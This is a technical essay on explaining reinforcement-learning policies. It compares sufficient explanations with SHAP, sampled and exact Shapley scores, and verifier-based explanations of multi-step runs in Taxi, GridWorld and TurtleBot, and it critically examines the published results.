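1. Keep only the rows of the sample whose output differs from the one to be explained.
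2. For each fixed feature, cross out the rows in which that feature has a different value from the input.
3. If every row has been crossed out, the set counts as sufficient. If any row remains, it is a counterexample.

The time needed grows only with the number of rows times the number of features. But a set that passes is only known to have no counterexample in the sample, and inputs outside the sample may still break it. Marques-Silva and colleagues describe such explanations as accurate for the data but not for the model. The version of the repair that works on large models therefore lacks the guarantee over all inputs that distinguished sufficient explanations from SHAP.

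Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with SHAP on ten tabular datasets and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, using models that ranged from logistic regression to a convolutional neural network. They gave both tools the same samples. They compared the five highest-ranked features using rank-biased overlap, which gives most weight to the top of the list and runs from 0 for no agreement to nearly 1 for identical lists. They ranked SHAP's scores once with their signs and once by absolute size, and concluded that there was "essentially no correlation" between the tools.

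Their own figures don't quite support that. Some overlap arises by chance, especially when there are few features, and its expected size for two random orderings is easy to calculate:

| Dataset | Features | Mean overlap of nuSHAP and SHAP | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 4 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| mux6 | 6 | 0.69–0.70 | 0.30 |
| adult | 14 | 0.31–0.37 | 0.13 |
| spambase | 57 | 0.41–0.42 | 0.03 |
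| clean1 | 166 | 0.12–0.17 | 0.01 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Agreement between the two tools is well above chance on every tabular dataset in the study, but on most datasets a user would still often see different features at the top. The comparison can't show which tool is right, because the two measure different things by definition.

The two methods had similar running times overall. On Iris, nuSHAP took 1.5 seconds per input and SHAP took almost no time, while on MNIST nuSHAP took 49 seconds and SHAP took 281. However, nuSHAP reused samples that SHAP had already drawn, and its times may not include drawing them.

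Relying on a sample causes the most trouble when there are many features. Two images of digits rarely match on even a modest number of chosen pixels, unless those pixels are blank in nearly every image. Once nuSHAP fixes a few pixels, the sample may contain no possible counterexample, so the set of pixels counts as sufficient for lack of data. The scores then depend heavily on which images happened to be in the sample.

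## Taxi and grid worlds small enough to explain exactly

When a world has only a few hundred states, a program can query the policy in every state. It can then compute both sufficient explanations and Shapley values exactly, without a verifier or sampling.

Taxi-v3, a common test problem for reinforcement learning, is about this size. The Farama Foundation's *Taxi* documentation page describes a grid of five rows and five columns with four marked squares: Red, Green, Yellow and Blue. A passenger waits at one of them and wants to go to another. The taxi can move in four directions, pick up the passenger or drop them off. The reward is normally −1 for each step, +20 for a delivery and −10 for an attempt to pick up or drop off in the wrong place. A state has four features: the taxi's row, its column, the passenger's location (a marked square or inside the taxi) and the destination. That makes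 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 500 combinations.

### Searching outward from one state

Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, explain an action by the region around the present state in which the policy keeps choosing it, together with the nearest states in which the policy chooses something else. For numerical features, such as the row, distance is the difference between the values. For categorical features, such as the destination, any change counts as 1:

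$$d(s,s') = \sum_{j\ \text{numerical}} |s_j - s'_j| \;+\; \sum_{j\ \text{categorical}} \mathbb{1}[s_j \neq s'_j]$$

Two states are neighbours if their distance is 1. This has nothing to do with how the taxi drives. Two squares with a wall between them are still neighbours, and so are two states that differ only in where the passenger wants to go. The search is breadth-first, which means that it visits near states before far ones:

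1. Put the state to explain in a queue.
2. Take the first state from the queue and query the policy there.
3. If the action is the same as in the original state, add this state to the region and put its unvisited neighbours in the queue.
4. If the action is different, record the state as part of the boundary and do not search beyond it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.

The boundary states closest to the start are the minimal counterfactuals. The search cannot miss any of them, because every earlier state on a shortest path to one is closer to the start and so still has the original action. The search makes one query for each state in the region or on its boundary. If the region is very large, a truncated version stops once it has found all the minimal counterfactuals.

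Elashkin and Grumberg applied the search to a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much reward each action will bring and selects the action with the highest estimate. They compared the network before, halfway through and after training.

| State | Training | Action | States in region |
|---|---|---|---|
| taxi and passenger at Red, destination Yellow | 0% | north | 9 |
| same | 50% | pick up | 3 |
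| same | 100% | pick up | 3 |
| taxi one square east of Red, passenger at Yellow, destination Green | 50% | north | 1 |
| same | 100% | south | 125 |

They conclude that regions shrink with training for actions that need precision, such as picking up, and grow for general navigation. Two states and one network are weak evidence for a general pattern, but the pickup region after training is about as large as the game's rules allow. A pickup is legal only if the taxi is on the passenger's square, so a policy that never attempts an illegal pickup can have at most four states in this region, one for each destination.

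The size of a region measures how consistent a policy is, but a policy can consistently choose bad actions. A policy that drove north in every state would have a region of 500, the largest possible. The untrained network's region of 9 is three times the size of the trained network's, and the untrained network drives into a wall there.

The same caution applies to small regions. Elashkin and Grumberg also examined an agent in MiniGrid, a set of simple rooms where the agent turns and steps forward until it reaches a goal. In one state the agent moves forward and the region has 16 states, which form a corridor leading toward the goal. In another it also moves forward, but the region has only 2 states, and shifting the agent one cell up makes it turn right instead. They call this policy brittle and infer that slight noise would change its behaviour. That is correct, but the change may be harmless.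 An empty room has many routes of nearly equal length, and a policy that picks among them arbitrarily will have small regions even if every route reaches the goal. Finding out whether the turn is a fault would require following the policy onward from the shifted cell. They also mention cases in which a different orientation would make the agent turn into a wall, and these are stronger evidence of a fault.

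### The destination missing from the pickup region

An exact region of this kind is enough to prove or refute every candidate sufficient explanation. Each set $E$ of features defines a block of states, those that agree with the present one on $E$. If $E$ is sufficient over all 500 combinations, the policy takes the same action throughout the block. The search can reach any state in the block by changing the features outside $E$ one unit at a time, so the whole block lies inside the region. Conversely, if the region contains the whole block, $E$ is sufficient. Taxi has four features, so there are only 16 sets to check. Elashkin and Grumberg don't use their regions this way.

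The trained agent's pickup region contains only three states. Freeing the destination alone gives a block of four states, and freeing any other feature gives at least five. These blocks are too large to fit in the region, so no feature can be free, and the only sufficient explanation is the complete state.

This result is surprising because the destination should not matter when the taxi is next to its passenger. Elashkin and Grumberg note that the three states differ only in their destinations, which they call irrelevant to whether the pickup is legal. But they do not say which of the four destinations is missing or why.

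The destination left out of the region is probably Red. Yellow is in the region because it is the destination in the state being explained. Green and Blue are ordinary trips, and a nearly optimal policy should pick up a passenger for either. With Red as the destination, the passenger is already waiting where they want to go. According to the Farama Foundation, no episode starts in this state, and it appears only just after a successful delivery to Red, when the episode is over. The network therefore never has to act in it. Q-learning doesn't correct its estimates for the state either, because the update after the last step of an episode uses only the reward, so the network's behavior there is a side effect of what it learned from other states.

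This is an inference, which a single query to the policy would settle. If the missing destination were Green or Blue, the policy would be leaving a passenger behind in a state that occurs in normal use. If it is Red, whether the taxi's position and the passenger's location suffice depends on the domain of the guarantee:

| Domain | States | Contains the Red-to-Red state | Minimal sufficient explanation |
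|---|---|---|---|
| all combinations of values | 500 | yes | row, column, passenger, destination |
| states an agent can observe, including after an episode ends | 404 | yes | row, column, passenger, destination |
| states that occur during an episode | 400 | no | row, column, passenger |

The last row gives the explanation a programmer would expect. The taxi's row, its column and the passenger's location are all necessary, because changing any one of them changes the action. The middle row shows how easy it is to choose the wrong domain, even when restricting it to reachable states to exclude impossible cases. The 404 states usually counted as reachable, a figure Elashkin and Grumberg also give, include the one state that invalidates this explanation.

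The 125-state navigation region is harder to interpret from its size. Elashkin and Grumberg describe the decision to go south as stable against changes in the passenger's location and the destination, and their diagram shows this for many combinations. If the policy is optimal, this cannot hold for all of them, because the taxi should go west when the passenger is waiting at Red, one square to the west. So either every sufficient explanation of going south includes the passenger's location, or the policy sends the taxi away from a passenger on the next square. The region could be large in either case, so finding out which is true requires checking the relevant block.

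Minimal counterfactuals differ in a similar way from contrastive explanations, which count how many features change but ignore how far each one moves. Suppose an action changes if the row changes by three, or if the passenger's location and the destination both change, and no smaller change affects it. The nearest counterfactual changes the passenger's location and the destination, at a distance of 2. The row alone is a contrastive explanation, but changing the action through the row requires a distance of 3, so that change is not a minimal counterfactual.

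### Scores for behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Shapley values can also be computed exactly. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) use their SVERL framework to explain three things about an agent: what it does, what it achieves by doing so, and what someone would predict it to achieve. All three explanations use the same Shapley formula, but each has its own characteristic function, which assigns a value to each set $C$ of known features.

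All three functions use the steady-state distribution $p^\pi$, which gives the share of its time that an agent following policy $\pi$ spends in each state, leaving out states in which the episode has ended. For behaviour, the value of $C$ is the average probability of action $a$ over the visited states that match the present state $s$ on $C$:

$$\tilde{\pi}^a_s(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(s',a)$$

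For outcomes, the value is the expected return, the total future reward $G$, of an agent that knows only the features in $C$ whenever it is in state $s$:

$$\tilde{v}^\pi_s(C) = \mathbb{E}_\mu[\,G \mid s\,]$$

Here $\mu$ is a modified policy. In state $s$ it chooses actions with the probabilities $\tilde{\pi}^a_s(C)$, and everywhere else it follows $\pi$ with full information. For predictions, the agent's behaviour stays the same and only the observer lacks information. If $\hat{v}^\pi(s')$ is the observer's estimate of the return from state $s'$, the value is

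$$\hat{v}^\pi_s(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\hat{v}^\pi(s')$$

Beechey and colleagues use noughts and crosses to show how outcome scores differ from prediction scores. A perfect player always draws against a perfect opponent, so no square helps to predict the result and all prediction scores are zero. But when the player must block a winning line, the opponent's two marks in that line get the highest outcome scores, because a player who didn't see them might lose.

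One of the grid worlds has just four squares and a goal, so it can be worked through in full. Square 1 is at (1, 1), square 2 is east of it at (2, 1), and squares 3 and 4 are north of square 2 at (2, 2) and (2, 3). The goal is north of square 4. Episodes start in square 1 or square 2 with equal probability. The agent goes east from square 1 and north from the others, losing 1 per step and receiving 10 at the goal. It visits square 1 in only half of the episodes, so it spends 1/7 of its time there and 2/7 in each of the other squares.

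Now explain the move east from square 1. With nothing known, the agent would go east with probability 1/7. If it knows that $x = 1$, it must be in square 1, so it goes east for certain. If it knows only that $y = 1$, it could be in square 1 or square 2, and square 2 is twice as likely, so it goes east with probability 1/3. A wrong move north hits a wall and costs a step. An agent that goes east with probability $p$ needs $1/p$ attempts on average and then three more steps, so its return is $7 - 1/p$. Beechey and colleagues calculate these returns, and the behaviour and prediction scores follow from the same definitions, assuming that the observer's estimates are correct:

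| Known | Probability of going east | Return | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/7 | 0 | 7.71 |
| $x$ | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| $y$ | 1/3 | 4 | 6.67 |
| both | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| **Score of $x$** | 0.76 | 4 | −1.19 |
| **Score of $y$** | 0.10 | 2 | −0.52 |

The coordinate $x$ has eight times the score of $y$ for behaviour but only twice the score for the outcome, because even a small chance of going east greatly improves the outcome for an agent that would otherwise keep hitting the wall. Both prediction scores are negative because square 1 is the furthest from the goal, and knowing either coordinate makes it more likely that the agent is there. The importance of $y$ for the same move therefore has three correct values, one each for behaviour, outcome and prediction.

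### An exact score does not prove that a feature forces the action

Over the four squares, $x$ is sufficient for going east from square 1, and $y$ is irrelevant. Yet $y$ receives a third of the credit for the return. Every number in the table is exact, so this is not an estimation error. As with the decision trees in which SHAP gives the deciding feature a score of zero, the score is correct but measures something other than relevance to the decision.

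A reader can't work out from the scores which features are sufficient. In another of the paper's examples, an agent circles clockwise through a grid of two rows and two columns, and each state has a number and a colour. In state (1, red) it goes east. No other state has the number 1 or the colour red, so either feature alone is enough to determine the move. On average the agent goes east a quarter of the time, and the number and the colour each get a behaviour score of 0.375.

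Compare a second policy, in a world with the four equally common states (1, red), (1, green), (2, red) and (2, green), that goes east only in (1, red). Knowing the number alone gives a probability of 1/2, and so does knowing the colour alone. The number's score is

$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(\tfrac12 - \tfrac14\big) + \big(1 - \tfrac12\big)\Big] = 0.375$$

and by symmetry the colour's score is the same. Two policies thus have identical exact scores, although in one of them either feature forces the action and in the other neither does. With two features, the scores depend only on the difference between the two one-feature averages, so the fact that both averages reach 1 for the first policy and only 1/2 for the second is lost.

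As with the braking vehicle, a set of features is sufficient over the visited states exactly when its average is 1. An exact calculation of the behaviour scores for Taxi computes the average for all 16 sets of features, which is enough to identify every set that is sufficient over those states. This information is lost when the averages are combined into scores, but a tool could print the 16 averages as well.

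Such a guarantee would cover only the states the policy visits. In Taxi, an episode can begin in any of 300 states where the passenger is waiting, so the guarantee would cover all of those. Once the passenger is in the taxi, it would cover only the states along the routes this policy takes.

The Red-to-Red state is a problem here too. Beechey and colleagues leave out states in which the episode has ended, so when the destination is unknown, the row, column and passenger's location give the trained pickup an average of exactly 1. They also discuss a version that fills in unknown features with values from an unrelated visited state. Roughly one time in four, it would fill in Red as the destination and query the policy in the Red-to-Red state, lowering the average to about 3/4. Beechey and colleagues prefer the first version because the second can create states that don't exist. The drawback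 of their preferred version is that a feature the policy never uses can get a nonzero score if it is correlated with one the policy does use.

### Learning the scores when there are too many states

An exact SVERL explanation requires an average over the states for every set of features, so with $n$ features the number of terms is proportional to $2^n$ times the number of states. Taxi requires a few thousand terms. Beechey and colleagues' largest example, a Minesweeper board of 16 squares with about 175,000 states, requires some 11 billion. Explaining outcomes takes even more computation, because each pair of a state and a set of features defines a new policy whose return has to be computed or estimated by simulation.

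Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train neural networks to predict the scores, a method they call FastSVERL. For behaviour, training has two stages. A first network $\hat{\pi}$ sees a state with some features hidden and tries to guess the policy's action probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,\pi(s,a) - \hat{\pi}(s,a \mid C)\,\big|^2$$

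It cannot always guess correctly, because different states look the same once features are hidden. The guess with the smallest squared error is the average over those states, which is exactly the characteristic function. A second network $\hat{\phi}$ then learns to output one score per feature, such that the scores of any set add up as closely as possible to the change that the set produces:

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = \mathbb{E}\,\Big|\,\tilde{\pi}^a_s(C) - \tilde{\pi}^a_s(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in C}\hat{\phi}_i(s,a)\,\Big|^2$$

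Training draws small and large feature sets more often than medium-sized ones, in proportions that make the Shapley values the best solution. A final correction divides any remaining difference equally among the features so that their values add up to the correct total. For outcomes, another network learns the return for each combination of state and known features.

Beechey and Şimşek prove that flexible enough, perfectly trained networks would return the exact scores for behaviour and predictions. They have no such proof for the network that learns returns, because it relies on deep Q-learning, which is not guaranteed to converge in general.

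They checked accuracy on versions of Mastermind, the code-breaking game, that are small enough for exact calculation. With 8 features and 53 states, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 for each component of an outcome explanation. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, which is not negligible for a behaviour score, since it is as large as the whole score of $y$ in the grid with four squares. Errors in the first network carried over into the scores. For behaviour and predictions, they could check games with up to 15 features and more than 100,000 states.

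Beyond that size, they could measure only whether training settled down. For behaviour explanations it did, and the number of training updates hardly changed as the game grew:

| Features | States (at least) | Updates, first network | Updates, second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 43 million | 1.10 million | 0.73 million |
| 30 | 3.5 billion | 1.29 million | 0.78 million |
| 36 | 280 billion | 1.18 million | 0.71 million |

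These figures suggest that the method is practical for large problems, although Beechey and Şimşek did not record the computing time or hardware. The figures give little evidence of accuracy, because the second network learns to match the first and can therefore learn a very good explanation of an inaccurate average. In the largest game, the scores for one position look sensible, with high values for the informative recent guesses and values near zero for the empty rows.

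One variant skips the first network, which removes a source of error. Whenever training needs an average, it draws a single matching state and uses the policy's action probability there. These values are noisy but correct on average, and in the small game this method halved the training time and matched the accuracy of training on exact averages. It cannot establish sufficiency, because a single state with a different action, among billions, would break a guarantee but barely change the average.

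### Debugging the taxi

Beechey and colleagues give exact scores for two states of an optimal taxi. In the first, the taxi is driving south toward a passenger at Blue who wants to go to Green. The passenger's location has by far the highest behaviour score, the row and column have moderate scores, and the destination has a small negative one. In the second, the passenger is on board and the taxi is driving to Blue. The passenger's location and the destination now matter about equally. This would reassure someone debugging the taxi, because the policy uses the passenger's location before the pickup and the destination afterwards.

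The small negative score is harder to use. Beechey and colleagues suggest that someone who knew the destination but not the passenger's location would expect the taxi to head for the destination, which is the wrong way. That explanation is about what an observer could infer from partial information, and it doesn't establish that the destination affects the taxi while the passenger is waiting. To check for an effect, a debugger could hold the other three features fixed and query the policy for each destination.

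The 2023 version of the paper accidentally swapped the scores of the taxi's $x$ and $y$ coordinates, and its text interpreted the swapped scores. Beechey and colleagues later corrected the error and wrote that the original discussion was "not entirely incorrect" but had considered only some of the combinations of features. Readers can evidently find a plausible explanation for wrong scores even in a world with four features and exact arithmetic, which is a reason to be careful with the sensible-looking scores from the large Mastermind game.

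When the half-trained taxi is one square east of Red and the passenger is at Yellow, it wrongly drives north. It is already in the top row, so it hits the wall and stays where it is, although Elashkin and Grumberg describe this as moving away from the passenger. The state doesn't change, so a deterministic policy will repeat the move until the episode reaches its 200-step limit.

Here STACHE finds a region containing only one state. The policy chooses an action other than north in all ten neighbouring states, so it does not go north everywhere in the top row. It may still drive into the wall in states further away, because the search stops at these neighbours. The corresponding sufficient explanation is the complete state, which adds no information. Neither result shows that going north is a mistake, so the person debugging the policy has to know that from the map.

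A weakness of the behaviour scores in this case is that their total shrinks as the fault becomes more common. They add up to the probability of going north here, which is 1, minus the average probability of going north. A stuck taxi makes the same decision up to 200 times, which raises that average. If one episode in ten gets stuck going north for 200 steps and the others take 20 steps each, more than half of all decisions are north, and the scores for this state add up to less than 0.5. Averaging the scores over many states doesn't help either, because Beechey and colleagues prove that each feature's average behaviour score over the visited states is exactly zero.

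The outcome scores are more useful, since they measure how the taxi's choice in this state affects its return. A taxi that knew less about its state would sometimes choose another direction and get away from the wall. Its return would be higher, so the outcome scores for the stuck state add up to a negative number. This can't happen with an optimal policy, because no change to its behaviour in one state can raise the return. A negative total therefore proves that the policy is not optimal, even if the debugger has never seen the map. However, the individual scores don't identify the better action.

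The guarantee is more useful for the pickup. The rules define when a pickup is legal, so a programmer can check the sufficient explanation against them. If the explanation contained the taxi's row and column but not the passenger's location, it would prove that the taxi tries to pick someone up at Red wherever the passenger is, losing 10 points each time the pickup is illegal. A low attribution score for the passenger's location would only suggest this.

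## Sequences of moves by two small navigation networks

Each of the taxi's explanations covered one decision in one state. Someone reviewing a robot often wants to understand a longer series of decisions, such as the ones that led it along a particular path. Explaining every move separately is repetitive, because much of what an agent observes at one step is unchanged at the next. In 2023, Bassan and colleagues defined sufficient explanations for whole sequences of actions, developed four ways to compute them, and compared them with LIME and SHAP on the same trained agents.

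### The two agents

In GridWorld, an agent crosses a ten-by-ten grid to reach a target. Its policy has eight features: the agent's two coordinates, the target's two coordinates, and four sensors facing up, down, left and right. A sensor reads 1 if an obstacle is on the next square, 1/2 if the nearest one is two squares away, and 0 if it is further. The agent can move in any of the four directions. Its network has two layers of 8 neurons each.

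TurtleBot is a robot that researchers use to test navigation. Its policy has nine features: seven lidar readings (distances measured by laser) taken 30° apart, and the angle and distance to the target. The robot can go forward, turn left or turn right. The policy's network has two layers of 32 neurons each.

GridWorld has only 810,000 combinations of feature values, so a program could explain a single move by running the network on all of them, as with the taxi. This doesn't work for sequences, because two consecutive states have more than 600 billion combinations before the movement rules exclude any. TurtleBot's readings are real numbers, so its states can't be listed even for one move. Bassan and colleagues therefore used a verifier called Marabou.

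The researchers recorded 100 runs for each task. In GridWorld, ten agents made ten runs each, of 6 to 14 steps. In TurtleBot, 100 agents made one run each, of 6 to 8 steps. The researchers explained every opening segment of every run, so a nine-step run yields nine sequences. This gives 931 sequences for GridWorld and 647 for TurtleBot, many of which overlap.

### What a sufficient explanation of several steps is

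Suppose an agent passes through the states $s_1, \dots, s_k$ and takes the actions $a_1, \dots, a_k$. An explanation is now a list of sets $E = (E_1, \dots, E_k)$, one for each state. The definition also needs a transition relation $T$, where $T(x, a, x')$ means that state $x'$ can follow state $x$ after action $a$. Write $x[E_t]$ for the values that the features in $E_t$ have in state $x$. The list $E$ is sufficient if

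$$\forall x_1,\dots,x_k:\quad \Big(\bigwedge_{t \le k} x_t[E_t] = s_t[E_t] \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{t<k} T(x_t,\pi(x_t),x_{t+1})\Big) \;\rightarrow\; \bigwedge_{t \le k} \pi(x_t) = a_t$$

In words, every possible sequence of states that matches the real one on the chosen features leads to the same actions. "Minimal" and "minimum" keep their earlier meanings, with features counted across all the states.

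Bassan and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network of three true-or-false inputs. When all three are on, its minimal sufficient explanations are the first two inputs together and the third alone. The braking vehicle has the same explanations, so we can use the vehicle in place of the network. Suppose the signal keeps its value from one step to the next, while the obstacle and the speed can change in any way. The vehicle brakes with all three features on, its speed drops, and it brakes again. Fixing the signal in the first state guarantees the first braking. It also keeps the signal on in the second state, which guarantees the second braking. So $(\{\text{signal}\}, \emptyset)$, which fixes only one of the six features across the two states, is sufficient for both actions.

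The guarantee covers only the sequences that the transition relation $T$ allows. In GridWorld, the target stays where it is, and each move changes one of the agent's coordinates by one square. The rules for the sensors are looser. A sensor's reading in the direction of travel can stay the same or rise by up to 1/2, so an obstacle two squares ahead can still be two squares ahead after the agent has moved toward it. This is impossible with fixed obstacles, but allowing it is safe because the proof then covers extra sequences, although explanations may be longer than necessary. A rule that excluded sequences that can actually occur would be worse, because the guarantee would not cover them.

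TurtleBot's transition rules cover only turns, so every action in the explained runs, except possibly the last, is a left or right turn. The results don't cover the robot driving around a room. The rules also keep lidar readings between 0.2 and 1, so the proofs leave out states with the closest obstacles.

These rules explain why one explanation for a whole run can be much shorter than separate explanations of its steps combined. A turn of 30° shifts each lidar reading to the neighbouring sensor, so only one new reading comes into view. An eight-step run has 72 inputs, but fixing the nine in the first state and one after each of the seven turns, 16 in total, determines the rest. In a 14-step GridWorld run with 112 inputs, 60 are enough, because the coordinates need fixing only once.

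Oddly, the formula also allows later states to force earlier actions. Suppose a GridWorld agent moves right seven times, from column 1 to column 8. No other seven moves cover that distance, so fixing the agent's column in the first and eighth states forces all seven moves, whatever the network computes. These two column values count as part of a sufficient explanation under the formula, but they don't help anyone understand the policy.

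### Four ways to compute one

The most direct method is to unroll the network by chaining $k$ copies of it together, with the transition rules as constraints between them. The whole run is then treated as a single decision with $k$ times as many features, so any algorithm for single decisions applies. However, every query involves a network $k$ times as large, and a verifier's running time can grow exponentially with network size.

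Explaining each step separately and combining the results needs much less computation. The combined explanation is always sufficient because each step's set guarantees that step's action on its own. But this method ignores information that carries over between steps, so for the vehicle it gives $(\{\text{signal}\}, \{\text{signal}\})$, in which the second signal is unnecessary.

The third method works forward through the run:

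1. Start with every feature of every state fixed at its actual value.
2. Run the greedy algorithm for single decisions on the first state, which leaves a set that forces the first action.
3. Do the same for the second state, but ask the verifier whether the second action can change given the features kept so far and the transition rules.
4. Continue in the same way to the last state.

Each query in this method needs only one copy of the network. By the time the search reaches step $i$, the features it has kept already force the first $i-1$ actions, so it can write those actions into the transition rules as constants. For the second step, the verifier has to check only this:

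$$\forall x_1, x_2:\quad \Big(x_1[E_1] = s_1[E_1] \;\wedge\; x_2[E_2] = s_2[E_2] \;\wedge\; T(x_1,a_1,x_2)\Big) \;\rightarrow\; \pi(x_2) = a_2$$

The first state can still vary in its free features, but the query no longer includes $\pi(x_1)$, because its value must be $a_1$. The states after step $i$ don't need a copy of the network either, because they keep all their actual values, so no later action can change unless action $i$ does. Each step adds a few simple constraints to the query, but the part that is slow to verify stays the same size.

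Finding a minimum explanation this way is much harder. The best choice for the whole run may use a larger set in the first state, so the search has to combine every sufficient set for the first step with every sufficient set for the second, and so on. A single GridWorld state has 256 subsets of features.

The fourth method avoids much of this by looking for contrastive explanations and tracing them backward. Neural networks are often sensitive to small changes, so small contrastive explanations tend to be easy to find. For each step, the method finds sets of features whose change could alter that step's action, ignoring the rest of the run. It then checks whether the earlier states allow the change. In the vehicle's second state, the speed is low, so switching off the signal would release the brake. There are three possible outcomes:

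- If the signal can change freely between steps, switching it off in the second state is enough, and the set stands as it is.
- If the signal keeps its value, it has to be off in the first state as well. The contrastive explanation becomes $(\{\text{signal}\}, \{\text{signal}\})$, and the search continues backward from there.
- If braking itself switched the signal on, the signal could not be off in the second state after the vehicle had braked. The method then discards the set.

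The search can skip many combinations because the changed states always form an unbroken stretch that ends at the action being altered. If a state in the middle keeps all its actual values, earlier changes can't have any effect beyond it. After finding all the contrastive explanations, the method computes their smallest hitting set, which is the minimum sufficient explanation. For the vehicle with a lasting signal, the contrastive explanations are $(\{\text{obstacle}, \text{signal}\}, \emptyset)$, $(\{\text{speed}, \text{signal}\}, \emptyset)$ and $(\{\text{signal}\}, \{\text{signal}\})$. All three include the signal in the first state, so that signal alone is the minimum sufficient explanation.

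The forward and backward methods never use a later state to force an earlier action, so they don't produce the empty explanation of the seven moves to the right. They solve a stricter problem than the formula states, in which the features up to each step must force that step's action. Their results are minimal for the stricter problem, but not always for the formula. For example, if the forward method tries to free the vehicle's signal first, it ends at $(\{\text{obstacle}, \text{speed}\}, \{\text{signal}\})$. Under the formula, the signal in the second state would be enough alone, because the signal must have had the same value in the first. The stricter problem seems better for explaining behaviour, since an agent can't act on what it has not yet observed.

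### Times and sizes

Bassan and colleagues allowed three hours per step, so a ten-step sequence had 30 hours. The times and sizes below are averages over the sequences that each method finished.

| GridWorld | Average time (s) | Smallest size | Average size | Largest size | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Minimal:* unrolled | 304 | 5 | 33 | 112 | 98% |
| separate steps | 1 | 5 | 34 | 97 | 99.9% |
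| forward | 1 | 5 | 18 | 78 | 99.7% |
| *Minimum:* unrolled | 405 | 5 | 14 | 32 | 29.8% |
| separate steps | 4 | 5 | 35 | 98 | 98.3% |
| forward | 1,396 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 17.9% |
| backward | 39 | 5 | 7 | 16 | 99.7% |

| TurtleBot | Average time (s) | Smallest size | Average size | Largest size | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Minimal:* unrolled | 1,084 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 91.2% |
| separate steps | 1 | 4 | 24 | 54 | 100% |
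| forward | 764 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 97.1% |
| *Minimum:* unrolled | 2,228 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 27.1% |
| separate steps | 77 | 2 | 17 | 37 | 100% |
| forward | 637 | 2 | 6 | 11 | 28.8% |
| backward | 267 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 96.8% |

(The rows for separate steps use minimal or minimum explanations of each step, but the combined explanation need not be either.)

The backward method is clearly the best way to find minimum explanations. It solved nearly every sequence in both tasks, while the unrolled and forward searches ran out of time on about seven in ten or more. The average times understate its advantage, because the forward method's 1,396 seconds in GridWorld covers only the 17.9% of sequences it could finish, while the backward method's 39 seconds covers almost all of them.

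For minimal explanations, the speedup from using one copy of the network depends on the task. The forward method was about 300 times as fast as unrolling in GridWorld, but only about 1.4 times as fast in TurtleBot. Explaining TurtleBot's steps separately also uses one copy per query, but it took a second, while the forward method took 764 seconds. Most of that difference must come from the transition constraints, so avoiding extra copies saves only part of the time needed to explain a sequence.

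Some of the GridWorld explanation sizes for the unrolled network look wrong. The largest explanation listed as minimal has 112 features, which is every input of a 14-step run. The target doesn't move, so its coordinates in the second state follow from those in the first, and an explanation that includes both can't be minimal.

The minimum sizes are also hard to reconcile. For any one sequence, an exact search of the unrolled network should find a set no larger than the backward method's. Yet the unrolled search averaged 14 features over about 277 sequences, while the backward method averaged 7 over about 928. If both figures were right, the backward method's explanations for the remaining sequences would have to average about 4 features, but no method found an explanation with fewer than 5. Rounding could barely account for the difference. Perhaps the unrolled search sometimes kept features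 it could have dropped, for example when a query ran out of time. The times still show that unrolling is slow, but the GridWorld sizes are poor evidence that it gives longer explanations. In TurtleBot, where the sizes look consistent, the methods that guarantee minimality give explanations of almost the same length.

### Five features for eight moves

The minimum explanation for one eight-step GridWorld run contains five of the 64 features. Fixing part of the agent's location information in the first state and one sensor in the sixth forces the agent to follow the same path, whatever the values of the other 59 features. Explaining each step separately would take at least 40 features, since no GridWorld step had an explanation with fewer than five.

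An overseer might learn more from the features missing from the explanations. In most of the eight states, the explanation contains no obstacle sensor. If the transition rules allow a sensor in one of those states to report an obstacle on the next square, the proof means that the agent would drive into it. Ignoring the sensors would be a serious fault if obstacles could appear anywhere, but it would do no harm if they were always in the same places, because the agent could have learned a safe route from its position alone.

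The definition can also make an explanation longer for reasons unrelated to safety. It requires exactly the same action at every step, so the explanation may have to include a sensor that only affects which of two equally good routes the agent takes.

### LIME and SHAP on the same runs

Bassan and colleagues then tested whether LIME and SHAP would find sufficient sets. They chose these two because many other explanation methods for reinforcement learning change how the agent is trained, which rules out a comparison on finished agents. For each sequence, they took the size of the minimum explanation from the backward method and let LIME and SHAP select that many features. A selection passed if it shared a feature with every contrastive explanation, which is equivalent to being sufficient. These are the shares that passed:

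| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, LIME | 15% | 1% | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GridWorld, SHAP | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurtleBot, LIME | 20% | 0 | 0 | 2.1% | 1.1% | 0 | 0 |
| TurtleBot, SHAP | 23% | 2% | 2% | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bassan and colleagues call this "compelling evidence" for the significance of their approach. It is good evidence for the narrower claim that users shown the highest-scoring features should not assume those features force the action. Even for a single move, that assumption would be wrong at least three-quarters of the time.

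The test is less fair as a comparison between the two kinds of explanation. It allows only the smallest number of features that could succeed, and neither LIME nor SHAP tries to find the smallest sufficient set. A selection that misses one necessary feature fails, even if adding that feature would make it sufficient.

Ignatiev and colleagues had used a similar test in their 2019 study of boosted trees. LIME needs to be told how many features to return, so they gave it the size of a minimal explanation, not a minimum one. On the credit-risk dataset, minimal explanations averaged 9.0 features and minimum ones 6.3. LIME's selections were sufficient for 76% of the inputs in the loan data, 39% in the income data and 6% in the reoffending data. Its 15% and 20% on single moves fall within this range for ordinary classifiers.

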